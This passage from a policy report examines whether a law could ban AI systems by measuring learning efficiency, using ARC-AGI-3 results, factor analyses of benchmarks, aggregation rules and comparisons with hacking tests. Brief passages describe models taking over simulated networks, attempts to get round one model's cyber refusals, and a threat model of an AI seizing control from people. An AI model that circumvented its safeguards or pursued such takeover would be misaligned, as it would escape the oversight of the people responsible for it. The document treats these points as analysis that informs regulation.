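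The statute would probably have relied on ARC Prize's official procedure, which in March gave every model the same prompt, with no tools or special harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, the closest successor to that procedure, so it would have been legal. But few people would use Astra that way. With the memory features that OpenAI recommends to its customers, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

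Lowering the threshold to 50 per cent would not have solved the problem. Astra would then have been illegal at its three highest reasoning settings and legal at the other three under the Standard harness. OpenAI could have offered to sell it with those three settings switched off, and the regulator would have had to decide whether the law applied to the model or to the version on sale.

There might not have been a valid score. According to TBPN Digest, ARC Prize had a cap of $10,000 per official run in March, to stop companies from buying a better score with more computing. Every Astra run cost more than that. A statute that copied the cap would have excluded all 12 results in September, but leaving it out would have let companies buy better scores. ARC Prize had also replaced the human baseline in April, three weeks after the law passed.

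OpenAI had finished training Astra before anyone knew its score. If the ban covered development, the company would already have broken it, though it could fairly have replied that no one could have known the score beforehand. It could also have called ARC Prize to testify that Astra was not AGI. Prosecutors would have answered, probably correctly, that the statute banned any system that reached the score, whether or not it was AGI. Congress would still have had to explain why a high score on 55 puzzle games should be a crime.

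## Does measuring learning avoid the problem of uneven abilities?

A law that measures learning escapes the problem of jaggedness only if AI systems learn more evenly than they perform. GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games at least as efficiently as people, but those games are all one kind of task. To get from a score like that to a legal definition, a drafter needs a longer argument:

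1. AI systems have uneven skills because developers train them unevenly, not because the systems are uneven learners.
2. The ability to learn is close to a single quantity, so a system that quickly learns one unfamiliar task will quickly learn others.
3. One score on unfamiliar tasks can therefore replace a long list of tasks.

Employers reason similarly when they hire graduates. An insurance company that hires a history graduate with no knowledge of insurance is betting that someone who learned history well will learn insurance well too. This is a reasonable bet for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on very different ones, and what the scores have in common helps predict job performance. The same inference may not work as well for AI.

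### Uneven training can cause uneven learning

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description of language models. It argues that a reasoning model can automate work in a domain when the underlying model has absorbed enough knowledge of the domain and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right, as programming does through software tests. Collecting the knowledge and building automatic checkers costs money, so companies begin where they expect a return. If this is right, a model's strengths and weaknesses mostly reflect where developers have invested.

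That is good evidence that uneven skill comes from uneven training. But ARC Prize also concludes that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge, which suggests that the model's learning is uneven too. Learning a new task from a few examples takes reasoning, so a model that reasons well only about domains it knows will learn new tasks quickly in those domains and slowly elsewhere.

A model will probably learn a new programming language much faster than the informal rules of a new office, even though both tasks are new to it. It has read code in hundreds of languages, and every program it tries either runs or fails. Hardly anyone has written down the office's rules, and a mistake there may take weeks to cause trouble.

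People's learning depends on knowledge too, although ARC Prize says that human reasoning isn't bound by it. In a well-known psychology experiment, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when it is about who may drink alcohol, though the logic is the same. So if an examiner divides a system's learning speed by a person's, the ratio can vary between domains because the system's abilities are uneven, because people's are, or both.

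GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how hard it is to tell knowledge from learning. OpenAI was puzzled that the model did badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it could beat *Pokémon FireRed* and a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI blamed the harness, and its changes to the harness did raise the score. Knowledge could also explain some of the gap. *FireRed* dates from 2004 and players have covered it thoroughly online, and *Slay the Spire 2* is the sequel to a popular 2019 game, while the ARC-AGI-3 games have no such history.

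ARC Prize published its account in April 2026, when the best models scored below 1 per cent on the new test. Astra's results in September weaken that account, because the games need almost no knowledge that a model could pick up from text. Astra learned well in a domain it had hardly seen, unless OpenAI trained it on similar games, which outsiders can't rule out. The account may still be right about domains where knowledge matters, and those include most jobs.

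Goldfeder and colleagues give a more general reason to expect uneven learners. Training one neural network on several tasks can improve its performance when the tasks have a similar structure, but can worsen it when they compete for the network's capacity, an effect called negative transfer. Some large models reduce the problem by sending different inputs to different groups of parameters, so a system that looks general may internally be a collection of specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist, and they think competition will favour the specialists.

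Their argument shows that a perfectly even learner is unlikely, but not how uneven real systems will be, which has to be measured. A company with a very large budget can afford capacity for many domains at once, and if training on one domain helps with others, the company has a reason to build a single broad system.

### One ability to learn, or several

Researchers who study human learning usually divide it into kinds, and Google DeepMind followed them in its framework for comparing AI with people (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). The framework has ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and learning, and it divides learning into six kinds. The last column of the table follows from how the ARC-AGI-3 games work and isn't part of the framework.

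| Kind of learning | What it involves | Do the ARC-AGI-3 games need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept formation | Picking out the key features of things and grouping them | Yes |
| Associative learning | Noticing which things or events go together | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning from the consequences of one's actions | Yes |
| Observational learning | Learning by watching someone else | No, because nobody demonstrates |
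| Procedural learning | Acquiring a skill through practice | A little, but the games are short |
| Language learning | Learning vocabulary and grammar, including those of programming languages | No, because the designers excluded language |

A system could therefore score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 without showing that it can learn from a demonstration or pick up a language. This matters because people who are good at one of the six kinds of learning aren't always good at the others. Burnell and colleagues note that a person's ability to learn procedures can differ from their ability to learn facts. People with severe amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed words about as quickly as anyone else and keep the skill for months, even though they forget having practised. Testing only their mirror-reading would suggest that they learn normally.

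The framework classifies human abilities, though, and a neural network might acquire all six kinds of learning in the same way. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to AI. They also list learning among the areas where existing tests have large gaps. So there are good reasons to measure the six kinds separately, but little evidence yet about how much the scores would differ.

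Burnell and colleagues also distinguish learning, which is taking in new information, from memory, which is keeping it. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on both. Astra scored far higher when ARC Prize let it use its developer's memory features, and OpenAI's changes for GPT-5.6 Sol also affected only what the model could keep. In DeepMind's terms, much of what looked like slow learning was forgetting. A statute could reasonably ignore the distinction, since a system that forgets what it learns isn't much use, but these results mean that one model can have several learning scores, depending on the software around it.

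The clearest sign of uneven learning on the ARC-AGI tests comes from experiments that ARC Prize ran before the launch of ARC-AGI-3. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent with one of these, the Duke harness, and 0.0 per cent without it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0 per cent both with and without the harness.

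ARC Prize took this as evidence that specially engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards AGI, because what works on some games doesn't carry over to others. The result also casts some doubt on the idea of a single ability to learn. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked from. With the same help, the same model learned one of these unfamiliar games about as efficiently as a person and learned nothing useful about the other.

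One ability can produce very different scores on tasks of different difficulty, and the game bp35 may simply be harder than tr87. Better evidence of uneven learning abilities would be a reversal, in which one system learns game A faster than a second system but learns game B more slowly. If there were only one ability, this would happen only by chance. Guanghan Ning's private test, Witness, produced one such case, in which Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 overall but worse in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, though a single game is weak evidence.

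Astra's results suggest otherwise. With its developer's memory features, it beat the human baseline on nearly every level in ARC Prize's tests. Large differences between games, like the one between tr87 and bp35, had almost disappeared within six months. The unevenness of the early models may have been a stage that systems pass through as they improve.

But Astra was consistent across games that all have fixed rules, a definite goal and an immediate response to every move. That consistency is a poor guide to how quickly it would learn other kinds of tasks, just as someone's ability to pick up every new card game in an evening is a poor guide to how long she would take to learn to swim.

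### What the general factor in AI test scores can show

Psychologists have a method for testing whether many abilities reflect a single underlying one. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern. Statisticians now call what the scores have in common a general factor. If AI systems had a strong general factor, it would be more plausible that a single number could describe a learner.

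To look for it, researchers collect many models' scores on the same set of tests and calculate how strongly each pair of tests is correlated. They then find the weighted combination of scores, called the first component, that accounts for the most variation between models. With 12 tests and a large sample, the first component would account for about 8 per cent of the variation if the tests were uncorrelated and 100 per cent if they were perfectly correlated. In people, the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

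A single factor explains a higher share of the variation in AI test scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores on 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis in July 2026. Four of them tested paid professional work and tool use. Among the 96 model versions with scores on all 12, every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but it used data from the same company, so it only partly confirms Zhu's result. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 per cent for 19 models on five older benchmarks.

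Some of this correlation is just progress over time. Later models are trained with better data and more computing power, so they beat earlier ones at nearly everything, and that alone makes any two tests correlate. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each score, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu made a similar correction to a measure that counts only the variation common to the tests, and the leading factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. Zhu's sample was so small, though, that the true effect could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

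Kearns (2026) concludes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for model size. People don't differ in this way, because nobody's brain is a hundred times larger than anyone else's. A regulator could use a general factor that mostly reflects size to estimate how much a developer had spent on a system, but a threshold on training computation already does this more cheaply.

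Models also show signs of specialisation beneath the general factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that combines many tests into one scale, mentions an analysis whose second component its author nicknamed "Claudiness" because it reflects strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models. Zhu predicted models' scores on each test of professional work from their scores on the other 11 tests. A simple average of those scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors did better under the type of statistical method that fitted best, but not under another type. The average therefore explains most of the variation, and specialisation probably has a small real effect.

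Krakauer's most striking result would count more strongly against using a single score, if it held up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That would suggest that AI systems are becoming more specialised. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

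The size of the general factor also depends heavily on the choice of tests. *BenchScope* (2026) looks for components inside individual benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variation in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, but only 16.5 per cent in BigCodeBench, another programming test. A regulator could therefore use SWE-bench Verified to argue that programming is a single ability, while a developer could use BigCodeBench to argue that it is not.

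All these studies measure skill, so they are only indirect evidence about learning. An earlier study of 591 models, which Krakauer discusses, found a strong general factor and concluded that it reflected achievement, with little sign of fluid intelligence. To test whether learning is a single quantity, researchers would need to measure how quickly many models learn many unfamiliar tasks. Results for each ARC-AGI-3 game could supply some of this data, but most models have scored close to 0 per cent and Astra close to 100, and scores at either end of the scale show almost nothing about how abilities differ.

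A more basic problem with using a general factor to defend a single score is that a ban compares AI systems with people, so it matters how uneven their abilities are relative to people's. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in managing staff, and an average person scores 50 in both. The two tests are perfectly correlated across the models, so one number captures all the differences between them. Yet every model does better than the person at mathematics and worse at management. A general factor shows that AI systems' abilities improve together, but not that any system is as good at one thing as at another.

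If a strong general factor solved the problem of uneven abilities, it would solve it for skill as well as for learning. A regulator could then measure skill on a few tests and infer the rest, so there would be much less reason to replace definitions based on performance with ones based on learning efficiency.

### Combining several learning speeds into one verdict

If learning speeds differ between domains, someone has to combine them into a single score. Suppose that in a hypothetical test, an examiner gives a system unfamiliar tasks in five domains and measures how fast it learns relative to people, where 1 means human speed. The system scores 3 in mathematics, programming and legal research, but 0.2 in managing staff and negotiating.

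| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3 + 3 + 3 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 5 | 1.88 | Banned |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 | about 1.02 | Banned, narrowly |
| Mean, with each speed capped at 1 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 5 | 0.68 | Legal |
| Time to learn all five, one after another | 5 ÷ 11 | about 0.45 | Legal |
| Minimum | The slowest domain | 0.2 | Legal |

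Each of these rules is reasonable. Under the mean, very fast learning in one domain can make up for slow learning in another. The geometric mean also allows this, but in proportion, so learning three times as fast as people in one domain cancels learning three times as slowly in another. The capped mean counts faster-than-human learning as equal to human learning, and the minimum depends only on the weakest domain.

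The fourth rule compares the total time needed to learn all five domains. A person who needs a month for each domain would take five months. The system needs a third of a month for each of its three fast domains and five months for each of its two slow ones, or 11 months in all. If a company ran five copies at once, each learning one domain, they would need five months, as long as the person takes to learn the domains in sequence. So the verdict could depend on how many copies a company runs.

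Published measures treat uneven abilities differently. Chollet's formula averages scores without capping them, so it would place this system well above the human level if its scores were expressed relative to people. RHAE, the score that ARC Prize developed from his ideas, caps the credit for beating people and squares scores below the human level. If each domain were a one-level game, the three fast domains would score 100 per cent each and the two slow ones 4 per cent each, for a total of about 62 per cent.

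DeepMind's framework compares a system with a sample of adults on each of the ten faculties, without combining the results into a single total. Burnell and colleagues treat a system that falls below the median person on even one faculty as having significant weaknesses. This is close to the minimum rule, as is Goldfeder and colleagues' requirement that a system be able to exceed people at any task they can do.

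The weights matter as much as the averaging rule. In the example, the two slow domains carry 40 per cent of the weight. If a legislator raised that to 41 per cent, the geometric mean would fall just below 1 and the system would become legal. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to the weights, and would fall below 1 only if the slow domains carried more than 71 per cent.

Dividing abilities into domains causes the same problem for learning as for skill. If the regulator treated managing staff and negotiating as one domain, the geometric mean would rise to 1.52. If it instead combined mathematics, programming and legal research into one domain of formal reasoning, the geometric mean would fall to 0.49. Only the minimum stays the same in both cases. But adding a domain can lower the minimum and never raise it, so a longer list makes it easier for a dangerous system to pass.

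Averages have the opposite weakness, since they can hide exceptional ability in one domain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index (ECI) that combines many benchmark scores into one number. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". A system that learned to break into computer networks ten times as fast as people, and everything else at a tenth of human speed, would average 2.08 times human speed if the regulator counted five domains, but only 0.28 times if it counted 55.

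Someone who favours a single score could reply that domains aren't separate, because a fast learner can use its strengths to get round its weaknesses. In one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote programs to find routes and predict guards' movements. A system that learns programming quickly might likewise build tools that help it to manage staff. If this happened often, the slow speeds in the example would understate what the system could soon do, and the uncapped mean would be the most sensible of the five rules. But it is hard to see how a program could make up for not knowing whom a new colleague trusts. The reply is strongest for domains that resemble programming, where the system was probably already fast.

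### How much of the problem is left

Measuring learning removes one defect of performance definitions, which let a system stay legal just because nobody has yet trained it to run a project or negotiate a lease. If the system could learn those skills as fast as a person, it would count as a fast learner from the day of its release. ARC Prize's account of how companies choose what to train suggests that a good deal of today's unevenness consists of gaps like these, though nobody has measured how much.

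Measuring learning still requires drafters to choose tasks and weights, but they would list the domains in which examiners test a system's learning instead of the jobs it can do. That list could be much shorter, because one unfamiliar task in a domain can stand in for many familiar ones, and it would need fewer revisions as systems mastered particular jobs. But a shorter list gives each domain more weight, so arguments over what to include would matter more. The rule for combining the results matters at least as much as it did for skill. In the example, changing the rule moved the same system's score from nearly twice the human level to a fifth of it.

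Systems still learn some kinds of tasks faster than others, and the size of the difference is unknown. Astra learned evenly across dozens of puzzle games, but because reasoning depends on knowledge and exact feedback, there is good reason to expect larger differences between, say, programming and managing people. An experiment could settle much of this by measuring how fast one system learns new tasks in domains that differ in how much text exists about them and how quickly mistakes become apparent. Without such results, a score on puzzle games can't be treated as a measure of general learning ability, and a statute that used one would ban systems that are good at learning puzzle games, whether or not they learn other things well.

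## Does learning efficiency track the dangers a ban is meant to prevent?

Even a score that measured learning perfectly in every domain would be a poor basis for a ban if fast learners were no more dangerous than slow ones. Supporters of a ban mostly fear systems that people could not control or that would help someone build weapons or attack computer networks. Whether learning efficiency tracks those dangers can be partly checked, because testers have now measured both learning and a dangerous skill in several AI systems. Hacking is the most useful skill for the comparison, since it has been measured in many models.

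### Four kinds of system

Learning efficiency does not reliably track danger. Some real systems do well on learning tests and are good at hacking, some are poor at both, some are good only at learning tests, and some are good only at hacking.

| | Weak on a learning test | Strong on a learning test |
|---|---|---|
| **Little hacking skill** | GPT-4o: 5% on ARC-AGI-1 | Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle solver: 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 |
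| **Much hacking skill** | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |

Whether a system is "weak" or "strong" depends on what it is compared with on the same test. The Tiny Recursive Model beat much larger models of its time on ARC-AGI-1, but its score of 44.6 per cent is lower than the average person's.

GPT-4o and Astra fit the idea that learning efficiency and danger go together. GPT-4o stalled early in a simulated attack on a company network, according to The Decoder. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened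 target given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material before, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. It couldn't have learned those two from its training data, so its hacking skill probably draws on some of the same abilities as its success with unfamiliar games. But OpenAI made this assessment itself, and one model can't establish a general link between learning efficiency and hacking skill.

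### Claude Opus 4.6: a capable hacker that failed the games

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, is the best-documented case of a skilled system with a very low score on a learning test. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, gave it a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, finds or estimates how long people take to do them, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. As METR (2026) had explained in January, it measures how much human labour a system can replace at that success rate, so the result doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours.

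The 12-hour figure is uncertain. It drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes if METR counts only its private tasks, and other reasonable curves would lower the original figure by up to 35 per cent. The model is also much less reliable than "12 hours" suggests, since METR's figures imply a horizon of only about an hour at 80 per cent success. But even seven hours is far longer than the half-hour maximum that ARC Prize gave its human testers for each game.

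The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking directly with "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that runs from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, averaged 22 and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts.

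GPT-5.5 may be an even clearer example. AISI later reported that it also took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. But it scored only 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, far below the threshold of a ban on systems that learn games as efficiently as people.

There are three reasons to doubt that Opus 4.6 was really a poor learner:

- **The harness may have held it back.** According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it too did badly on the games until OpenAI changed the memory settings. Opus 4.6 might also have gained from better memory.
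- **It did well on the older tests.** Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, give its scores as 93.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They put the average person at 77 and 60 per cent. Practice on similar puzzles may have helped the model, but a law that set the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2 as its limit would have banned it.
- **Hacking involves learning too.** Nobody gave Opus 4.6 a map of the simulated network, so it had to discover how the machines fitted together.

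Opus 4.6 is therefore better evidence about the tests than about learning itself. But a regulator has only the tests to go on, and a model that is good at hacking scored almost nothing on the newest one.

### Small programs that do well on the tests

A ban based on learning efficiency could also cover harmless systems. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0 per cent, and DeepSeek R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8 per cent. The Tiny Recursive Model only turns one coloured grid into another, so it can't read an email or write one that tricks somebody into revealing a password.

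It isn't a fast learner either. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it for about three days on four powerful graphics processors, using 1,000 altered versions of each example with the colours swapped or the grid rotated. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public version of the model, which scored 40 per cent by answering 1,000 variants of every puzzle and taking a majority vote. With a single try at each puzzle, it scored 29.25 per cent.

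The model also receives a code that identifies each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the codes with blank or random ones and left the grids unchanged, the score fell to zero. They suggest that the model uses the code to retrieve a stored method for that puzzle. They haven't confirmed this by looking inside the network, but if they are right, nearly all the learning happened during the days of training, and the model might be unable to solve a puzzle that had no code, whereas a person needs only the examples.

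Interactive games don't completely solve the problem. ARC Prize held a contest on an early version of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, using three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which moves changed the picture and tried those more often. In one of the public games, it clicked almost 350 times without result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. It scored 12.58 per cent, ahead of every entry that used a language model, and took about 256,000 actions in all. ARC Prize acknowledged that random search could beat some of the games and promised to make later games more resistant to it. StochasticGoose's score can't be compared with the 0.5 per cent that Opus 4.6 got on the finished test, which used different and harder games.

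Liew (2026) claims in *Explore Before You Solve* that simple strategies can still beat all 25 public games in the finished version, ten of them in a single blind move. That is hard to believe because each game has at least six levels, and a software flaw that Liew describes may explain much of the result. Liew also reports that a program that searches through sequences of moves scored 30 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that score covers all 55 hidden games or only some of them. If the score holds up, the search program did about as well as Claude Opus 5 did on its own set of games in July.

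An inspector who looked at the Tiny Recursive Model would see within minutes that it was harmless. But a statute that banned every system above a certain score would give the inspector no discretion to exempt it. Limiting the ban to systems that can learn several kinds of task, including some that involve language, would exclude most such harmless systems.

### Why fast learning could be dangerous

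The main argument for a learning threshold is that a test of skill goes out of date. Headroom is the gap between what a system can do when tested and what it could do later. A system that learns quickly could show no dangerous hacking skill in a test because it had never tried to hack anything, then show that skill in the same test a few weeks later.

When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it took over the simulated network in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no model had managed before. AISI concluded that jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases". But Anthropic presumably produced this jump with further training, so it is evidence of headroom, not of a model teaching itself. Mythos Preview's results were also still improving at the largest amount of computing that AISI allowed,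 and OpenAI's two settings show that the software around a model can matter just as much. A learning test would miss headroom that comes from a developer's later work or a customer's budget.

A threshold based on efficiency could miss copies that learn different jobs at once and later pool what they have learned, even though they would increase headroom. Suppose a system needs 100 times as much practice as a person to learn a job, and so stays legal. If a thousand copies could divide the practice, they would finish in a tenth of the person's time.

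The strongest argument that learning efficiency tracks danger concerns the worst outcome, a system taking control away from people. People would fight back and change tactics when something failed, so the system's stored skills would become less useful. Ordinary players came to beat OpenAI Five at Dota 2 by adapting in this way. A stolen password or a software flaw likewise works only until a defender notices. A system that couldn't learn would therefore struggle to keep control of anything for long. The argument is weaker if an attack does its damage before anyone can respond, or if a human accomplice adapts on the system's behalf.

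### Why learning may matter less than it seems

Harm also requires access and resources. OpenAI's description of the Critical level includes the phrase "with the right tools and access", and AISI gave the models it tested access to a simulated network with no active defenders and told them to attack it. Developers can restrict access without changing what a model knows or how it learns. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and OpenAI sells it only to approved security customers.

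This is a good reason to regulate access as well, but it counts equally against every threshold based on what a system can do, including those based on skill. Supporters of a ban on development would add that developers can't always control access, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

The objection specific to learning is that a system doesn't need to learn what it already knows how to do. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers increased the scale of language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at around 34 per cent. The larger models were nevertheless potentially more dangerous.

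A simple formula shows how knowledge and learning trade off:

Time until dangerous = (know-how needed − know-how stored) ÷ learning speed

Suppose that breaking into a bank takes 100 units of know-how. The figures are invented, and real learning doesn't proceed at a constant rate.

| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how stored at release | 98 | 10 |
| Units learned per day | 1 | 15 |
| Days until it can break into the bank (100 units) | 2 | 6 |
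| Days until it can do something no one has yet done (1,000 units) | 902 | 66 |

A threshold of five units a day would ban F and allow E, though E could rob the bank four days sooner. F is far more dangerous for the harder task. Learning speed matters more than stored knowledge when the danger lies well beyond what anyone already knows how to do, but less when the danger is a familiar crime. A ban on superintelligence is mainly about dangers beyond current knowledge, which is a point in favour of a learning threshold. However, the weapons and hacking that worry legislators today are mostly familiar dangers.

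### A system that learns any trade in a week

A system could know very little on the day of release but be able to learn any trade in a week, from plumbing to hacking. A three-year apprenticeship takes about 156 times as long. No known system comes close to this, though the hypothetical one resembles Sutskever's superintelligent 15-year-old.

A system that could learn a trade in a week would fail every test of dangerous skill on its first day, but a learning threshold would cover it. If an inspector visited every three months, a single copy could learn 13 trades between visits, and the inspector might not discover that it had learned to hack until after a robbery. In the same three months, a system that learned at an apprentice's pace would get about a twelfth of the way through its first trade. Both would reach a threshold set at human learning speed, but only the faster one could become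 dangerous between inspections.

The system would still need material to learn from and somewhere to practise. Its developer could train it to refuse lessons in hacking, but such training is imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round Astra's cyber restrictions, Astra refused only 91.5 per cent of the requests, even though it refuses far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A system that learns quickly might need only the few lessons it did not refuse.

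The danger also depends on how good the system eventually becomes, which learning efficiency alone doesn't measure. If it learned every trade in a week but never got beyond the level of an average tradesman, a thousand copies would be a very useful workforce and perhaps a serious criminal gang, but they wouldn't obviously be able to defeat a government. Copies of a system that learned just as quickly but went on to surpass the best person in each trade might be able to.

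### Sole trigger, one of several, or a warning sign

If a legislature set thresholds that matched the four-case table's high and low ratings on each measure, four simple rules would give the following results.

| Rule | GPT-4o | Opus 4.6 | Tiny Recursive Model | GPT-6 Astra | Any trade in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High learning score | Legal | Legal | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| High skill | Legal | Banned | Legal | Banned | Legal |
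| Either | Legal | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Both | Legal | Legal | Legal | Banned | Legal |

A ban triggered only by a learning score would cover a harmless model that solves puzzles and allow one that is good at hacking. Allowing Opus 4.6 isn't necessarily a mistake, because hardly anyone considers it a superintelligence. In late November it still ranked seventh in a general ranking based on users' blind votes, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), so banning it would have taken away a popular product. But a future model could have far more stored skill and still be allowed because it did badly on the learning test.

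A ban that required both high skill and a high learning score would protect harmless programs, but it would miss the fast learner without high skill, which is the best reason to measure learning at all. A ban triggered by either one would cover that learner, but it would also cover the puzzle solver unless the learning test included many kinds of task.

The law could instead treat a high learning score as a warning sign and require the developer to submit to closer examination. False alarms would then do little harm, since an examiner could clear the Tiny Recursive Model in an afternoon without anyone facing prison. The examiner could also let a fast learner study a dangerous skill in a sealed laboratory and see how much it learned.

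The warning might come late, however. Direct hacking tests raised concern about Astra first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), from 7 August, said the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. ARC Prize published Astra's scores on the games almost four weeks later, on the day the model was released. ARC Prize could have tested it sooner if OpenAI had given it access, but hacking is well enough understood that there is little reason to use puzzle games instead of testing for it directly.

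A learning score is more useful for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. For now, the evidence supports using it as a warning sign, alongside direct tests of dangerous skills. It would justify a ban on its own only if examiners could show that a system learned many kinds of task so much faster than people that it could become dangerous before anyone tested it again.

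## How a statute could define a learning-efficiency threshold

Whether a learning score triggers a ban or only a closer examination, the statute has to specify what examiners measure, on which tasks and compared with whom. A few laws and legislative papers already mention learning, but none quantifies it.

### Learning in existing law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to using learning as a test. It places extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents, on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, one of which covers tests of a model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without additional training and its "adaptability to learn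 new, distinct tasks". EU law therefore already distinguishes a model's existing skills from its ability to learn.

The phrase about learning has little legal effect, though. It is one consideration among many, alongside the model's size and its number of business users, and the annex sets no minimum. A developer whose model is on the list has more duties but may still sell it. The European Commission's examples of the criteria in its published guidance include capability evaluations, users, scalability and access to tools, but not learning.

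Before the Act passed, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined adaptability as one of four ways to tell general-purpose systems from fixed-purpose ones. The other three were the number of distinct tasks a system can do, how well it does them, and whether it develops abilities it was not trained to have.

Nobody seems to have measured adaptability for the purposes of Annex XIII. The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how to test models under the Act, and two of the resulting studies are relevant, though neither represents official policy. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests six existing benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and machine-learning engineering. All six measure how well a model performs, not how fast it improves.

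*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring learning efficiency, because one of its four domains is "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction". It grades each test question by how much of this ability the question demands, then finds the grade at which a model succeeds half the time. The questions call for some learning, but the result is still a measure of skill, because a model that needed 50 examples could get the same grade as one that needed two.

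American law has used learning to define AI. Section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for 2019, the annual law on US military policy, gives five alternative definitions. The first, as Stanford Law School quotes it, covers any artificial system that either works in unpredictable circumstances with little supervision or "can learn from experience" and improve as it receives more data. Two others, which appear in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, list learning among abilities such as perception and planning. Aspen Digital comments that the drafters preferred breadth to precision.

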